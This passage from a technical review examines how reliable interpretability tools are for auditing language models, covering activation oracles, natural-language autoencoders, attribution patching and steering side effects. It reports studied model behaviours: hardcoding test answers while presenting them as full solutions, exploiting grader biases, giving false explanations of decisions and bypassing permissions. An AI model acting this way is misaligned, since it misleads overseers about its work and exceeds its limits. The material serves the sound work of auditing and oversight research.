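The paper also discusses text inversion, in which the oracle infers what the surrounding text probably was and answers from that. Such an answer can be correct, but a language model that read only the transcript could have given it too. In an informal test by Karvonen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B wrote a description of the film *Her* with 14 details, 3 of them wrong. When asked whether the target was confident, an oracle flagged three statements, two of which were wrong. Asking Qwen3-8B ordinary follow-up questions worked about as well. The researchers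 called the test highly anecdotal and did not pursue it further.

An agent's question can also shape the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and asked one about a reply to a question on bypassing electronic locks. It confidently gave an unrelated theory about how memorable brand names are. Simple changes in the wording of questions shifted their evaluation scores by up to 10% in either direction. They think their minimal training recipe probably made both problems worse, but they also warn more generally that an oracle can produce a plausible answer from the question alone, for example when asked whether the target thinks the user is Russian.

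This matters in a chain because an agent's question usually contains its current hypothesis. An agent that has read the label "distrust of banks" might ask whether the target distrusts banks. A "yes" could be due more to the question than to the activation, in which case the agent would be counting the label as evidence twice.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows one way to limit this problem. The researchers ask an oracle whether the target believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and compare the scores the oracle assigns to the two words instead of reading a free-text answer. Because the oracle may favour the option it read last, they ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results, which removes much of the bias from word order. But the method works only for a hypothesis the investigator already has, and it can't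 reveal that both options are wrong.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that oracles answered correctly on 17% to 65% of samples. Accuracy varied widely by subject. An oracle was almost always correct on a task about gender, but gave few correct answers on another task, PersonaQA. These errors would be less of a problem if an agent knew which answers to trust, but asking the oracle how confident it is doesn't help. In one of the paper's examples, an oracle reported 100% confidence in each of two answers.

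For free-text answers, the best-calibrated measure in that paper was how often twenty sampled answers to the same question agreed. The oracle tool in AuditBench returns five answers for each token, so the agent there could do a rough version of this check. The check can catch guesses that vary between samples, but not a mistake that the oracle makes every time, which a leading question might well produce.

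### Natural-language autoencoders

An NLA avoids the problem of leading questions because it takes no questions, but its descriptions still contain a lot of invented detail.

Part of the reason is how training begins. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read text excerpts and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The NLA's two models learned from these guesses before joint training began. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt is deliberately leading and that it introduces unknown biases.

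False claims are typically close to the truth. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a specific source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that did not appear in the passage. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64% of this NLA's claims about themes were plausible given the text, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged these claims and made some mistakes.

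#### Why false details survive training

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, work out what the training reward can and can't detect. Both the original activation $H$ and the rebuilt version $u$ have length 1, so the squared distance between them is

$$\lVert H - u \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,H \cdot u$$

The rebuilding model sees only the description $z$. Many activations could have led to the same description, and the best the model can do is to point $u$ in the direction of their average, $\mu(z) = \mathbb{E}[H \mid z]$. The smallest expected error is then

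$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

With a perfect rebuilding model, the expected reward therefore depends only on this average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that correctly rules out up and down is informative, but left and right still average to zero. The expected error is 2 with or without the description, so training doesn't reward this information.

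The same formula implies that if the NLA adds a false detail unrelated to the activation, both the average and the error stay the same. A false detail may even reduce the error. For example, the name of the wrong Korean king still indicates to the rebuilding model that the passage is about Korean kings.

Training removes useless text from descriptions because the text takes up space. Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to each of Claude's guesses and trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on the result. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. Their explanation is that descriptions were limited to 150 tokens and an unchanging sentence gives no information about the activation.

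False claims that vary with the text survived much better. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner asked Claude for guesses that were related to the text but entirely false. The NLA that started from these guesses explained 68% of the variance in the activations, though only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. An NLA that started from ordinary guesses explained 70%, and the share of its claims that were plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during joint training.

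Almost wholly false text may be so good for reconstruction because a small true part accounts for most of the score. Even when Claude made up everything else, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each guess, which deals with that last word, explained 67% of the variance. The experiments show that a high reconstruction score does not guarantee true descriptions, but they used one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger NLAs.

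#### How much is false

Lek and colleagues checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's description gave three different names, all wrong.

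The descriptions still carried a lot of information. Using only a description, the same judge could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. So an NLA can be a good source on a text's general subject even though it is unreliable on particular facts.

Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for their Claude NLAs. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three smaller models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The studies used different target models and judges, either of which could explain the disagreement. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs on auditing tasks, such as catching a model that has silently made something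 up. Every score improved early in training, but some later fell.

All the rates above come from comparing claims with the text the target read. This is the only check available, but it can understate an NLA's accuracy. If the target is planning to mention a rabbit and the description correctly reports the plan, a judge who sees only the text so far may mark the claim as unsupported. The check also can't measure how often claims about the target's plans and beliefs are false, and those are the claims an auditor cares about most.

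A common criticism, summed up in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), is that a description can be specific enough to distinguish its activation from others without being accurate. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one released natural language autoencoder, using the model that rebuilds activations from descriptions to choose which of two descriptions matched an activation. The model chose the activation's own description over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to something false, it chose the original only 60.2% of the time.

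With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that result is hard to distinguish from chance. The test also treats the NLA's description as the true one. Given the error rates that Lek and colleagues report, many of the original descriptions probably contained false claims, so the judge may often have been choosing between a mostly false description and a slightly worse one. The result is consistent with an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted single claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

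#### Making the descriptions more reliable

Changing the reward helps somewhat. Lek and colleagues replaced it with one that accounts for the whole range of activations compatible with a description, not just their average. For the target that pointed up, down, left or right, this reward does favour the description that rules out up and down. With the new method, Flow-NLA, 61% to 73% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, depending on the model, compared with 78% to 84% when they retrained with the old reward. Usefulness stayed about the same. Bazzani and Mossing also report fewer false claims after making changes that included letting NLAs read several layers and positions at once.

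For now, users have to allow for these errors when they read the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes more than details, and trust a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. When they ran an NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, recurring claims were more likely to be true. An agent can follow the same rule only if it keeps several descriptions. If it copies one striking claim into its notes, it can't check later whether the claim appeared once or ten times.

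The choice of layer also affects what an NLA's descriptions include. For the model that exploits grader biases, an NLA from a layer just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned reward models. Descriptions from NLAs two-thirds of the way through the network never did, although they often mentioned individual biases. An agent with only the later NLA could have listed the model's odd behaviors accurately but missed their connection to reward models.

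### From a description to the next question

In AuditBench, agents worked with imperfect descriptions of SAE features. The labels came from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and were made for the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. If the retraining that produced the target models changed what a feature responds to, its label would not reflect the change.

For each token, the tool kept the 50 most active features, then applied the filters for syntax and for a shared theme. Both filters use only the labels, not the texts behind them. A useful feature mislabeled as punctuation would therefore be removed, while several wrong labels on the same theme could be mistaken for a coherent signal.

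For the bias against AI regulation, the SAE's labels identified only a subject and didn't show that the target was biased. The agent had to keep asking about AI policy until the replies showed that the target was sceptical of regulation for AI in particular. A roughly correct label was enough because the behaviour appears whenever a conversation turns to specific AI legislation, so the agent could learn the rest by chatting with the target.

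The rise from 1 successful run in 16 to 8 probably overstates how much the SAE helps. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the case to illustrate how a tool can help, and averaged over all behaviours, the SAE brought little benefit on any type of target. This target was also one of the 12 they used to tune their tools, including the cut-off in the filter for shared themes. Agents did better on it with other tools, succeeding in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools that generate varied prompts automatically.

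Equally relevant labels did not help with another behaviour, Hardcode Test Cases. When this target gets a programming problem that has no solution, it writes code that just returns the answers the tests expect, and presents this as a complete solution. The SAE produced the label "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is about as close as one could expect from a label based on inputs. The agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and failed to find the behaviour.

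Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of thinking of the right hypothesis. Someone who already knows the behaviour can easily see that the label fits it, but the label also fits many harmless habits of a model that writes code. The agent would have had to set an impossible problem and supply tests for it to expose the behaviour, and nothing in the label suggested doing so.

The label described the material that activated the feature, but the agent needed to know what the target does with that material. A label based on the feature's effects might have mentioned fixed answers or skipped calculations, if the feature has such effects. AuditBench did not include effect-based labels, so its results don't show whether they would have led the agents to ask better questions.

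## Attributions that point to the wrong cause

Investigators use attribution to find out whether a feature affects the model's reply. Most attribution scores are approximations that can fail in several known ways, but an agent will usually treat a feature with a high score as a cause.

### Patching and its shortcut

The exact method is activation patching. It takes two prompts, a clean one that produces the behaviour and a reference prompt that differs in some controlled way and doesn't produce it. For the savings-account chatbot, the clean prompt might ask about switching to a better account and the reference prompt about opening a first one. The software runs both and stores the activations. It then runs the clean prompt again, but overwrites the activation of one component $n$ with its value from the reference run. If $L$ measures the output, for instance how much more likely the model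 is to write "stay" than "switch", the component's effect is

$$I(n) = L(\text{clean run with } n \text{ overwritten}) - L(\text{clean run})$$

Every component needs a run of its own. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect as the change in activation multiplied by the gradient of the output measure:

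$$\hat{I}(n) = \left(n_{\text{ref}} - n_{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n = n_{\text{clean}}}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all components at once. It would be exact if the output kept changing with each component at the same rate as at the starting point.

Often it doesn't. Suppose a component sets a score $s$ that controls how strongly the model attends to some word, and the attention weight is $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, a curve that flattens out near 0 and 1. To keep the sums easy, let the output measure equal the attention weight. The score is 6 on the clean prompt and −6 on the reference prompt, so the true effect is

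$$\sigma(-6) - \sigma(6) = 0.0025 - 0.9975 = -0.995$$

At $s = 6$ the curve is almost flat, with a gradient of about 0.00247. Attribution patching gives

$$(-6 - 6) \times 0.00247 = -0.030$$

The first component's score is 3% of its true effect. A second component with a true effect of only −0.1, to which the output responds linearly, would get an accurate score and rank above the first, so an agent that followed up the top score would study the wrong component.

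The estimate can also overstate the effect. If the clean score is 0, where the curve is steepest, and the reference score is −6, the true effect is about −0.5 and the estimate is −1.5. Averaging the gradient over several points between the clean and reference scores makes the estimate much more accurate. In the first example, five evenly spaced points bring it to −1.00. Integrated gradients is based on this idea and requires one backward pass per point.

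Kramár and colleagues describe a second way to miss a cause. A component may affect the output both directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the shortcut overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total falls to 0.01. They modified the method to reduce both kinds of miss. They also recommend patching the top-ranked components exactly, which removes those whose scores were too high. This check can't recover components that were left out of the top ranks because their scores were too low.

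#### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching, a shortcut, with exact patching on 14 pairings of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the shortcut's average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the pairing. The error was 61% on factual recall in Gemma-2-9B, the largest model tested at 9 billion parameters, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest models.

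For example, when GPT-2 processes sentences like the earlier ones about Mary and John, it uses an attention head that detects repeated words. This head ranks 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The known circuit (the set of components that does the task) has 20 heads, so keeping only the top 20 by attribution patching would drop this one. Attribution patching still recovered 95% of the circuit, which would have been enough for an agent interested in the general picture.

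Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, so looking at the component alone doesn't reveal it. Zhang and Wang instead compute the next term in the approximation. With $\delta$ for the change in activation and $H$ for the second derivatives of the output measure, the corrected estimate and a warning score are

$$\hat{I} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta, \qquad \tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{I}|}$$

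In the worked example, $\tilde{R}$ is about 6, far above the 0.3 threshold for flagging a component. The correction only moves the estimate from −0.03 to −0.21, so the flag is more useful here than the correction. On Pythia-410M, flagging at 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64% of the flags were false alarms. An agent could still use the flag to decide which components to check with exact patching.

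### When exact patching misses a cause

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists reasons even exact patching can mislead. The substituted value may not fit the rest of the run, several circuits may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on a pattern spread over many activations, none of which does much alone.

Models also compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that disabling one attention layer can cause another to take over part of its work. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of ordinary text and found that many attention heads in the later layers have such backup, though it is imperfect.

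Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the score for "stay", and when the software disables A, head B adds 1.5 more than before. Patching then gives A an effect of 0.5. This correctly measures how much the output would change without A, but it understates A's contribution to the original output by three quarters. An agent that sees only the 0.5 can't tell whether A is a minor component or an important one with a backup. If the backup were complete, the measured effect would be 0, and the agent would probably stop investigating A.

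### Attribution graphs trace a substitute model

An attribution graph adds another approximation because the software traces a replacement model rather than the target model. In the replacement model, trained features stand in for the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a version in which cross-layer transcoders supply these features, and a feature read in one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

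For each prompt, the software copies the original model's attention patterns into the replacement and adds a correction at each layer for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so the replacement's activations match the original's exactly. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the corrections would produce it however bad the features were. When researchers replaced the activations completely with the features' reconstructions, the model's top prediction agreed with the original's on only about 50% of prompts. Because the software copies the attention patterns, the graph can't show why the original model attended to one word instead of another, so it will miss a cause that works by redirecting attention.

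*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building these graphs, reports that for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, the features typically explain 70 to 80% of the variance and the replacement score is about 0.8. That score is the share of the input words' influence on the output that passes only through features, so roughly a fifth passes through the corrections at some point.

The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no labels. Suppose the habit of discouraging people from switching is in an error node with 40% of the influence, and the "distrust of banks" feature has 15%. The bank feature may still be the strongest labeled node. The agent could see the problem from the graph, but only if it checked how much of the influence comes from unlabeled nodes.

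A good score for each layer also doesn't guarantee a good model of the whole. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction (how closely the features approximate each MLP's output) from replacement (how closely the whole substitute model behaves like the original). It argues for judging by replacement, because a change to the substitute should have the same effect as the same change to the original. An agent relies on these effects matching when it plans a steering test from a graph.

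### Other prompts and other methods give other causes

An agent usually runs attribution on one or a few prompts, with whichever method its software provides. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how much the results depend on those choices, using five models and six tasks with 1,000 examples each. They ran two attribution methods on the same examples and kept the top 10% of components as the circuit.

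The two methods' scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, measured as shared components divided by all components in either circuit, so two circuits of 100 components each would share about 37. The circuits that one of the methods found for two *different* tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, or about 72 components in 100. So the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

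High overlap between tasks suggests another kind of misleading attribution, in which the component matters for every task, not just the one being explained. With the method that produced the 0.56, disabling a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLPs lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. An agent that traces the advice on savings accounts to such a component has found something the model needs for answering questions in general.

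Looking at individual neurons doesn't solve this, because they have the opposite problem. Their circuits were specific to a task, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and MLPs. A neuron that scores highly on one complaint about savings accounts may well be absent from the circuit for the next.

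*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found the same kind of instability in the connections between components. The connections' scores varied markedly between inputs, and randomly resampling the inputs produced different circuits that were also less faithful to the original model. An agent that reports a cause after one attribution relies on a single example, compared with the thousand that Li and Subramani combine in their circuits.

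### Pando: which readings track a decision

None of these measurements shows whether attribution helps an investigator. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, each trained to follow a hidden rule. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of ten named fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car based on fields such as its colour, price and horsepower. In another, it judges whether a situation violates a policy, where the rule might be to answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk exceeds 70.

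The models also differ in how they explain themselves. A third learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to cite a false rule built from entirely different fields. Zhong and colleagues can therefore separate what a white-box tool adds from what an investigator could learn by asking the models.

For each target model, GPT-5.1 is given ten inputs with the target's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool on those inputs, and writes down the rule it infers. GPT-4.1 then uses that rule to predict the target's decisions on 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

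| Added to the ten examples | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The target's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Attribution graph | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the target model explains itself truthfully, asking it works best. Otherwise, the two gradient-based methods work better than the others, which do about as well as using no method. Relevance patching is a variant of attribution patching that replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from one layer to the next. *RelP* (2025), which introduced it, reports that it matches exact patching more closely than standard attribution patching does, mainly for MLP outputs and the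 residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to.

The gains in accuracy are small next to the margins of error, which are around two points either way. There is stronger evidence that the tools help identify the right fields. On a score that combines how many of the named fields are right with how many of the right fields were named, relevance patching reached 78.4 with no explanation trained, compared with 61.6 for the ten examples alone. A program that used no tools and took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples predicted 77.1% of decisions correctly. It was designed with the knowledge that the rule was a tree, but its result suggests that some of what the tools add could also come from better reasoning about the same examples.

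#### The subject of a decision and its cause

Zhong and colleagues then examined what the tools' scores depend on. For 80 of the car-buying models, they scored each field with each tool and split the variation in the scores into parts. One part depends on which field it is, such as colour or brand, and another on the field's value. Only the part that depends on whether the hidden rule uses the field is informative about the decision.

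Whether the rule used a field explained a further 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores after the other two parts were accounted for, compared with 19% for the plain gradient and 2% for the logit lens. The identity of the field explained 47% of the variation in logit lens scores. The logit lens score for colour therefore depends much more on the field being colour than on whether the rule uses it. The score reflects how the model represents the task, and the model represents a car's colour whether or not colour affects the decision.

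Another of their measures is how often a model whose rule uses a given field has a higher score for that field than a model whose rule doesn't. Guessing would give 50%. Averaged over the ten fields, relevance patching gets 90% and the gradient 85%, while every version of the SAE scores gets 50 or 51%. The logit lens gets 22% for colour, so it tends to score colour higher when the rule ignores it. An agent that used that score to choose its next question would do worse than one that chose at random.

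Gradients do well here, despite the errors that Zhang and Wang found, because Pando only tests which of ten parts of the input matter, and a rough score is enough for that. Finding the responsible component among thousands inside the model is harder. Combining gradients with SAE features removed the signal entirely. This is discouraging for attribution graphs, although the features came from a public collection trained on ordinary Gemma, not on models with the hidden rules.

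The other limit is that the agent in Pando can't choose its inputs or ask follow-up questions. The results therefore show whether a tool's output contains a good lead, but not what an agent would do with a bad one.

### CHIVE: from two concepts to a cause

Agents often draw causal conclusions from tools that give no attribution scores. Suppose an NLA's descriptions of the savings-account chatbot mention banks at the user's question and caution at the reply. These descriptions don't show that the subject of banks made the chatbot cautious, because banks would appear in any conversation about a savings account, and caution would appear in any cautious reply. To find out whether it did, the agent needs to know what the chatbot would have written if the user had asked about something else.

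Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a test for this question in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. Their system, CHIVE, collects unexpected behaviours from ordinary models with no planted quirk. It samples 30 replies to each prompt, using mostly real user conversations as prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out odd behaviours, then edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways and samples 30 new replies each time to see which edits make the behaviour more or less common. A separate judging step discards investigations whose experiments don't support the explanation.

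In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With the values 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE replaced the misleading parameter names with `a` and `b`.

Each investigation yields claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the measured rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved by at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss because they come from ideas the investigator thought worth testing. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured rates, not on the investigator's explanation.

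A predictor agent then reads the original conversation and a claim, and gives the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors can also make up to five calls to one tool: an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE with feature labels. The score is the chance that a true claim gets a higher probability than a false one, so 0.5 is guessing. For Gemma-3-27B, with 1,294 claims, the results were:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
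|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. Opus also did no better with tools on a second target, Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues tried to overturn the result by varying the number of calls and the number of tokens per call, restoring the claims they had filtered out for quality, and having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. None of these changes produced a gain.

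#### Why the descriptions didn't help

The tools did influence the predictors, which rules out the explanation that the agents ignored them. Karvonen and colleagues looked for another explanation in the NLA's output. The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the thing that the edit would change. But among 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour, a judge found a description stating that one caused the other for only 3 (0.6%). Including the descriptions of every token, not just the tokens the agent had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

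Vaguer hints were more common, appearing for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. On its own, such a hint would raise an agent's confidence in a claim from 50% to about 61%. But the agent had already read the conversation, and the hints mostly repeated it. Adding them to the conversation-only prediction improved the score by 0.001.

The tools also shifted answers toward "no effect." When the NLA changed Opus's verdict, that was the new verdict more than 80% of the time. Accuracy on the false claims rose from 74% to 81%, while accuracy on the true ones fell from 73% to 63%. Opus seems to have treated a causal link's absence from the descriptions as evidence that the link didn't exist. But the descriptions omit real links 99.4% of the time, so an omission should hardly affect a prediction.

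Two of the cases that Karvonen and colleagues describe show how similar a good inference and a bad one can look. They come from earlier runs, so they illustrate the results but are not part of them.

In the first case, a user pasted the output of a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from a finished program. Gemma explained the expression `*&a5` as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising the code, when it is a by-product of decompiling. Gemma gave the same explanation when it saw the expression alone, an outcome the predictor had to forecast. From the conversation, the predictor guessed that the surrounding decompiler output had prompted the explanation, and gave this outcome a probability of 0.25. It then read the NLA's descriptions, which mentioned preventing compiler optimisation throughout Gemma's explanation but never mentioned decompilers. The predictor concluded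 that Gemma had memorised the association and would repeat it anywhere, and raised the probability to 0.72.

In the second case, a user asked what goals people set when they stream on Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma called a tool and filled in the channel as "xqc", a well-known streamer. Gemma had copied the name from its only occurrence in the prompt, as the default setting of a different tool. From the conversation alone, the predictor gave a probability of 0.56 that changing this default would change the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions at those tokens were about giving examples of famous streamers, which made it plausible that Gemma had thought of a celebrity. The predictor adopted this explanation and lowered the probability to 0.32, but changing the default removed the behaviour.

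In both cases the predictor ruled out part of the prompt as a cause because the descriptions were about something else. It could not tell from the descriptions alone when that reasoning would work.

#### How far the result reaches

In earlier tests, the same kinds of tool helped agents investigate models trained to have a hidden quirk. Karvonen and colleagues think the results differ because of where the cause is found. A planted quirk often shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an agent can succeed by looking for anything out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which the agent has already seen.

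A common defence of such tools is that they suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an NLA had helped to explain a behaviour, including one where Claude Opus 4.6 answered 491 although its tool had returned 492. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. For the 491 case, the published cause was the first guess in all 20 attempts. In the least successful pairing of case and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in 6 of 10 attempts. The tools could still help people find hypotheses, especially in a large pile of transcripts with no obvious starting point. But the results suggest that once someone has noticed a particular behaviour, choosing between explanations is harder than thinking of them, and the tools failed to help with that choice.

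Karvonen and colleagues describe the test's limits. The predictors could only read activations, because steering or patching the target would have come close to running the experiment whose result they were meant to predict. CHIVE therefore provides little evidence about attribution by patching. The behaviours are also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories, and more sophisticated behaviour might have clearer internal representations. Finally, the task is a proxy, since anyone who can sample from the target can make the edit and observe the result, whereas auditors most need interpretability tools when no clean experiment is available.

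Those harder cases include some from Anthropic's own system cards for new models. In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a claim that a model saw its bypassing of permissions as legitimate. The claim is reassuring only if that belief affected the model's behavior, so that it would have held back if it had seen the bypass as illegitimate. They conclude that causal claims based on tool outputs "should only be treated as suggestive evidence". They also point out that most of these case studies don't compare the findings with those of an investigator who had read only the transcript, so nobody can tell how much of the evidence came from the tools.

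## Side effects of steering

An agent that can steer the target can test a suspected cause by changing an activation and seeing whether the reply changes, rather than guessing from descriptions. But the result is easy to misread. The intervention may alter far more than the agent intended. Even when it does exactly what the agent intended, its effect may be unrelated to why the target originally behaved as it did.

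### What steering adds

Steering replaces an activation $h$ with $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength, usually at a single layer and for every token of the prompt and the reply.

Investigators often get $v$ from contrasting prompts. Software runs the target on prompts that express a trait and on prompts that suppress it, then subtracts one average activation from the other:

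$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

Any other systematic difference between the two sets of prompts also ends up in $v$. If the prompts that express distrust of banks are angrier than the others, steering with $v$ will add some anger. With an SAE, $v$ is the direction $d_f$ of a single feature. Nobody has to write prompts, but the agent knows what it is adding only from the feature's label.

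Even a carefully made $v$ usually overlaps with other traits. Let $g_j$ be the gradient for trait $j$, which measures how the model's tendency to show that trait responds to small changes in the activation. For small $\alpha$, steering changes the trait by about

$$\alpha \, g_j \cdot v$$

Suppose $g_j \cdot v$ is 0.8 for talk about banks and 0.2 for refusing requests (invented figures). At strength 1 the changes are 0.8 and 0.2, and at strength 5 they are 4 and 1. So an agent that increases the strength until it can see the intended change also increases the side effect by the same factor. At high strengths the approximation also breaks down, because later layers receive activations unlike those in training. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) notes that this disruption harms fluency and general capabilities.

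### How large the side effects are

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters towards one behaviour at a time and measured the effect on 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and initiative. They used 96 prompts and five strengths, all within the range where the text stayed intact, and sampled four replies at each strength. Another language model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on each behaviour.

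Steering didn't reliably change 15 to 20 of the behaviours it targeted, depending on the model, so an agent that steers and sees no change has learned little. Where steering did work, it also significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average, and the median size of these side effects was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007, so most of the side effects came from the particular directions used, not from disturbing the model in general.

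About 64% of the variation followed a single trade-off between elaborate and terse replies. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness also made the model disclose more uncertainty. An auditing agent that saw only the disclosures might wrongly conclude that the model had been concealing uncertainty.

Steering towards disclosing uncertainty, however, made the replies less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In the approximation above, the effect of A on B depends on $v_A$ and $g_B$, while the effect of B on A depends on $v_B$ and $g_A$, so the two need not match. For the same reason, comparing steering directions with each other is a poor way to predict side effects. The best similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained 23% of the variation.

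They found no positive relation between a direction's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusals. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* cites earlier work that found such similarity does predict lost safety, so the question is unsettled. The paper also offers a partial remedy by learning the harmful part of a steering vector and removing it while keeping the intended effect. Ong and colleagues instead predict side effects before any steering, based on how activations in ordinary text carry over from one layer to a later one. For the major side effects they flagged, they correctly predicted whether there would be an increase or a decrease in 68 to 78% of cases.

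#### Traits that auditors look for

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods on three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. It steered the models to suppress refusals, reduce made-up claims or reduce social bias, then measured the effects on other behaviours using 18 datasets. Social behaviours such as flattering agreement with the user worsened by up to 76%. Suppressing refusals lowered accuracy on questions of everyday morality by up to 26%. Steering against made-up claims shifted the political slant of the models' answers by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model.

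The average side effect on reasoning was below 2%. An agent that checks only whether a steered target can still solve problems could therefore miss large changes in the traits it is auditing. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models pack more concepts into an activation than it has dimensions, so steering one concept also shifts others.

Steering can change refusals even when the direction has no obvious connection to safety. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering in a random direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2 and 27%. The abstract on the conference site gives a range of 1 to 13% and adds that harmless-looking SAE features had comparable effects. Ong and colleagues found only a tiny average shift from random directions, which is compatible with these results because an average over many behaviours and mostly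 ordinary prompts can hide occasional failures on harmful ones.

#### Steering compared with asking

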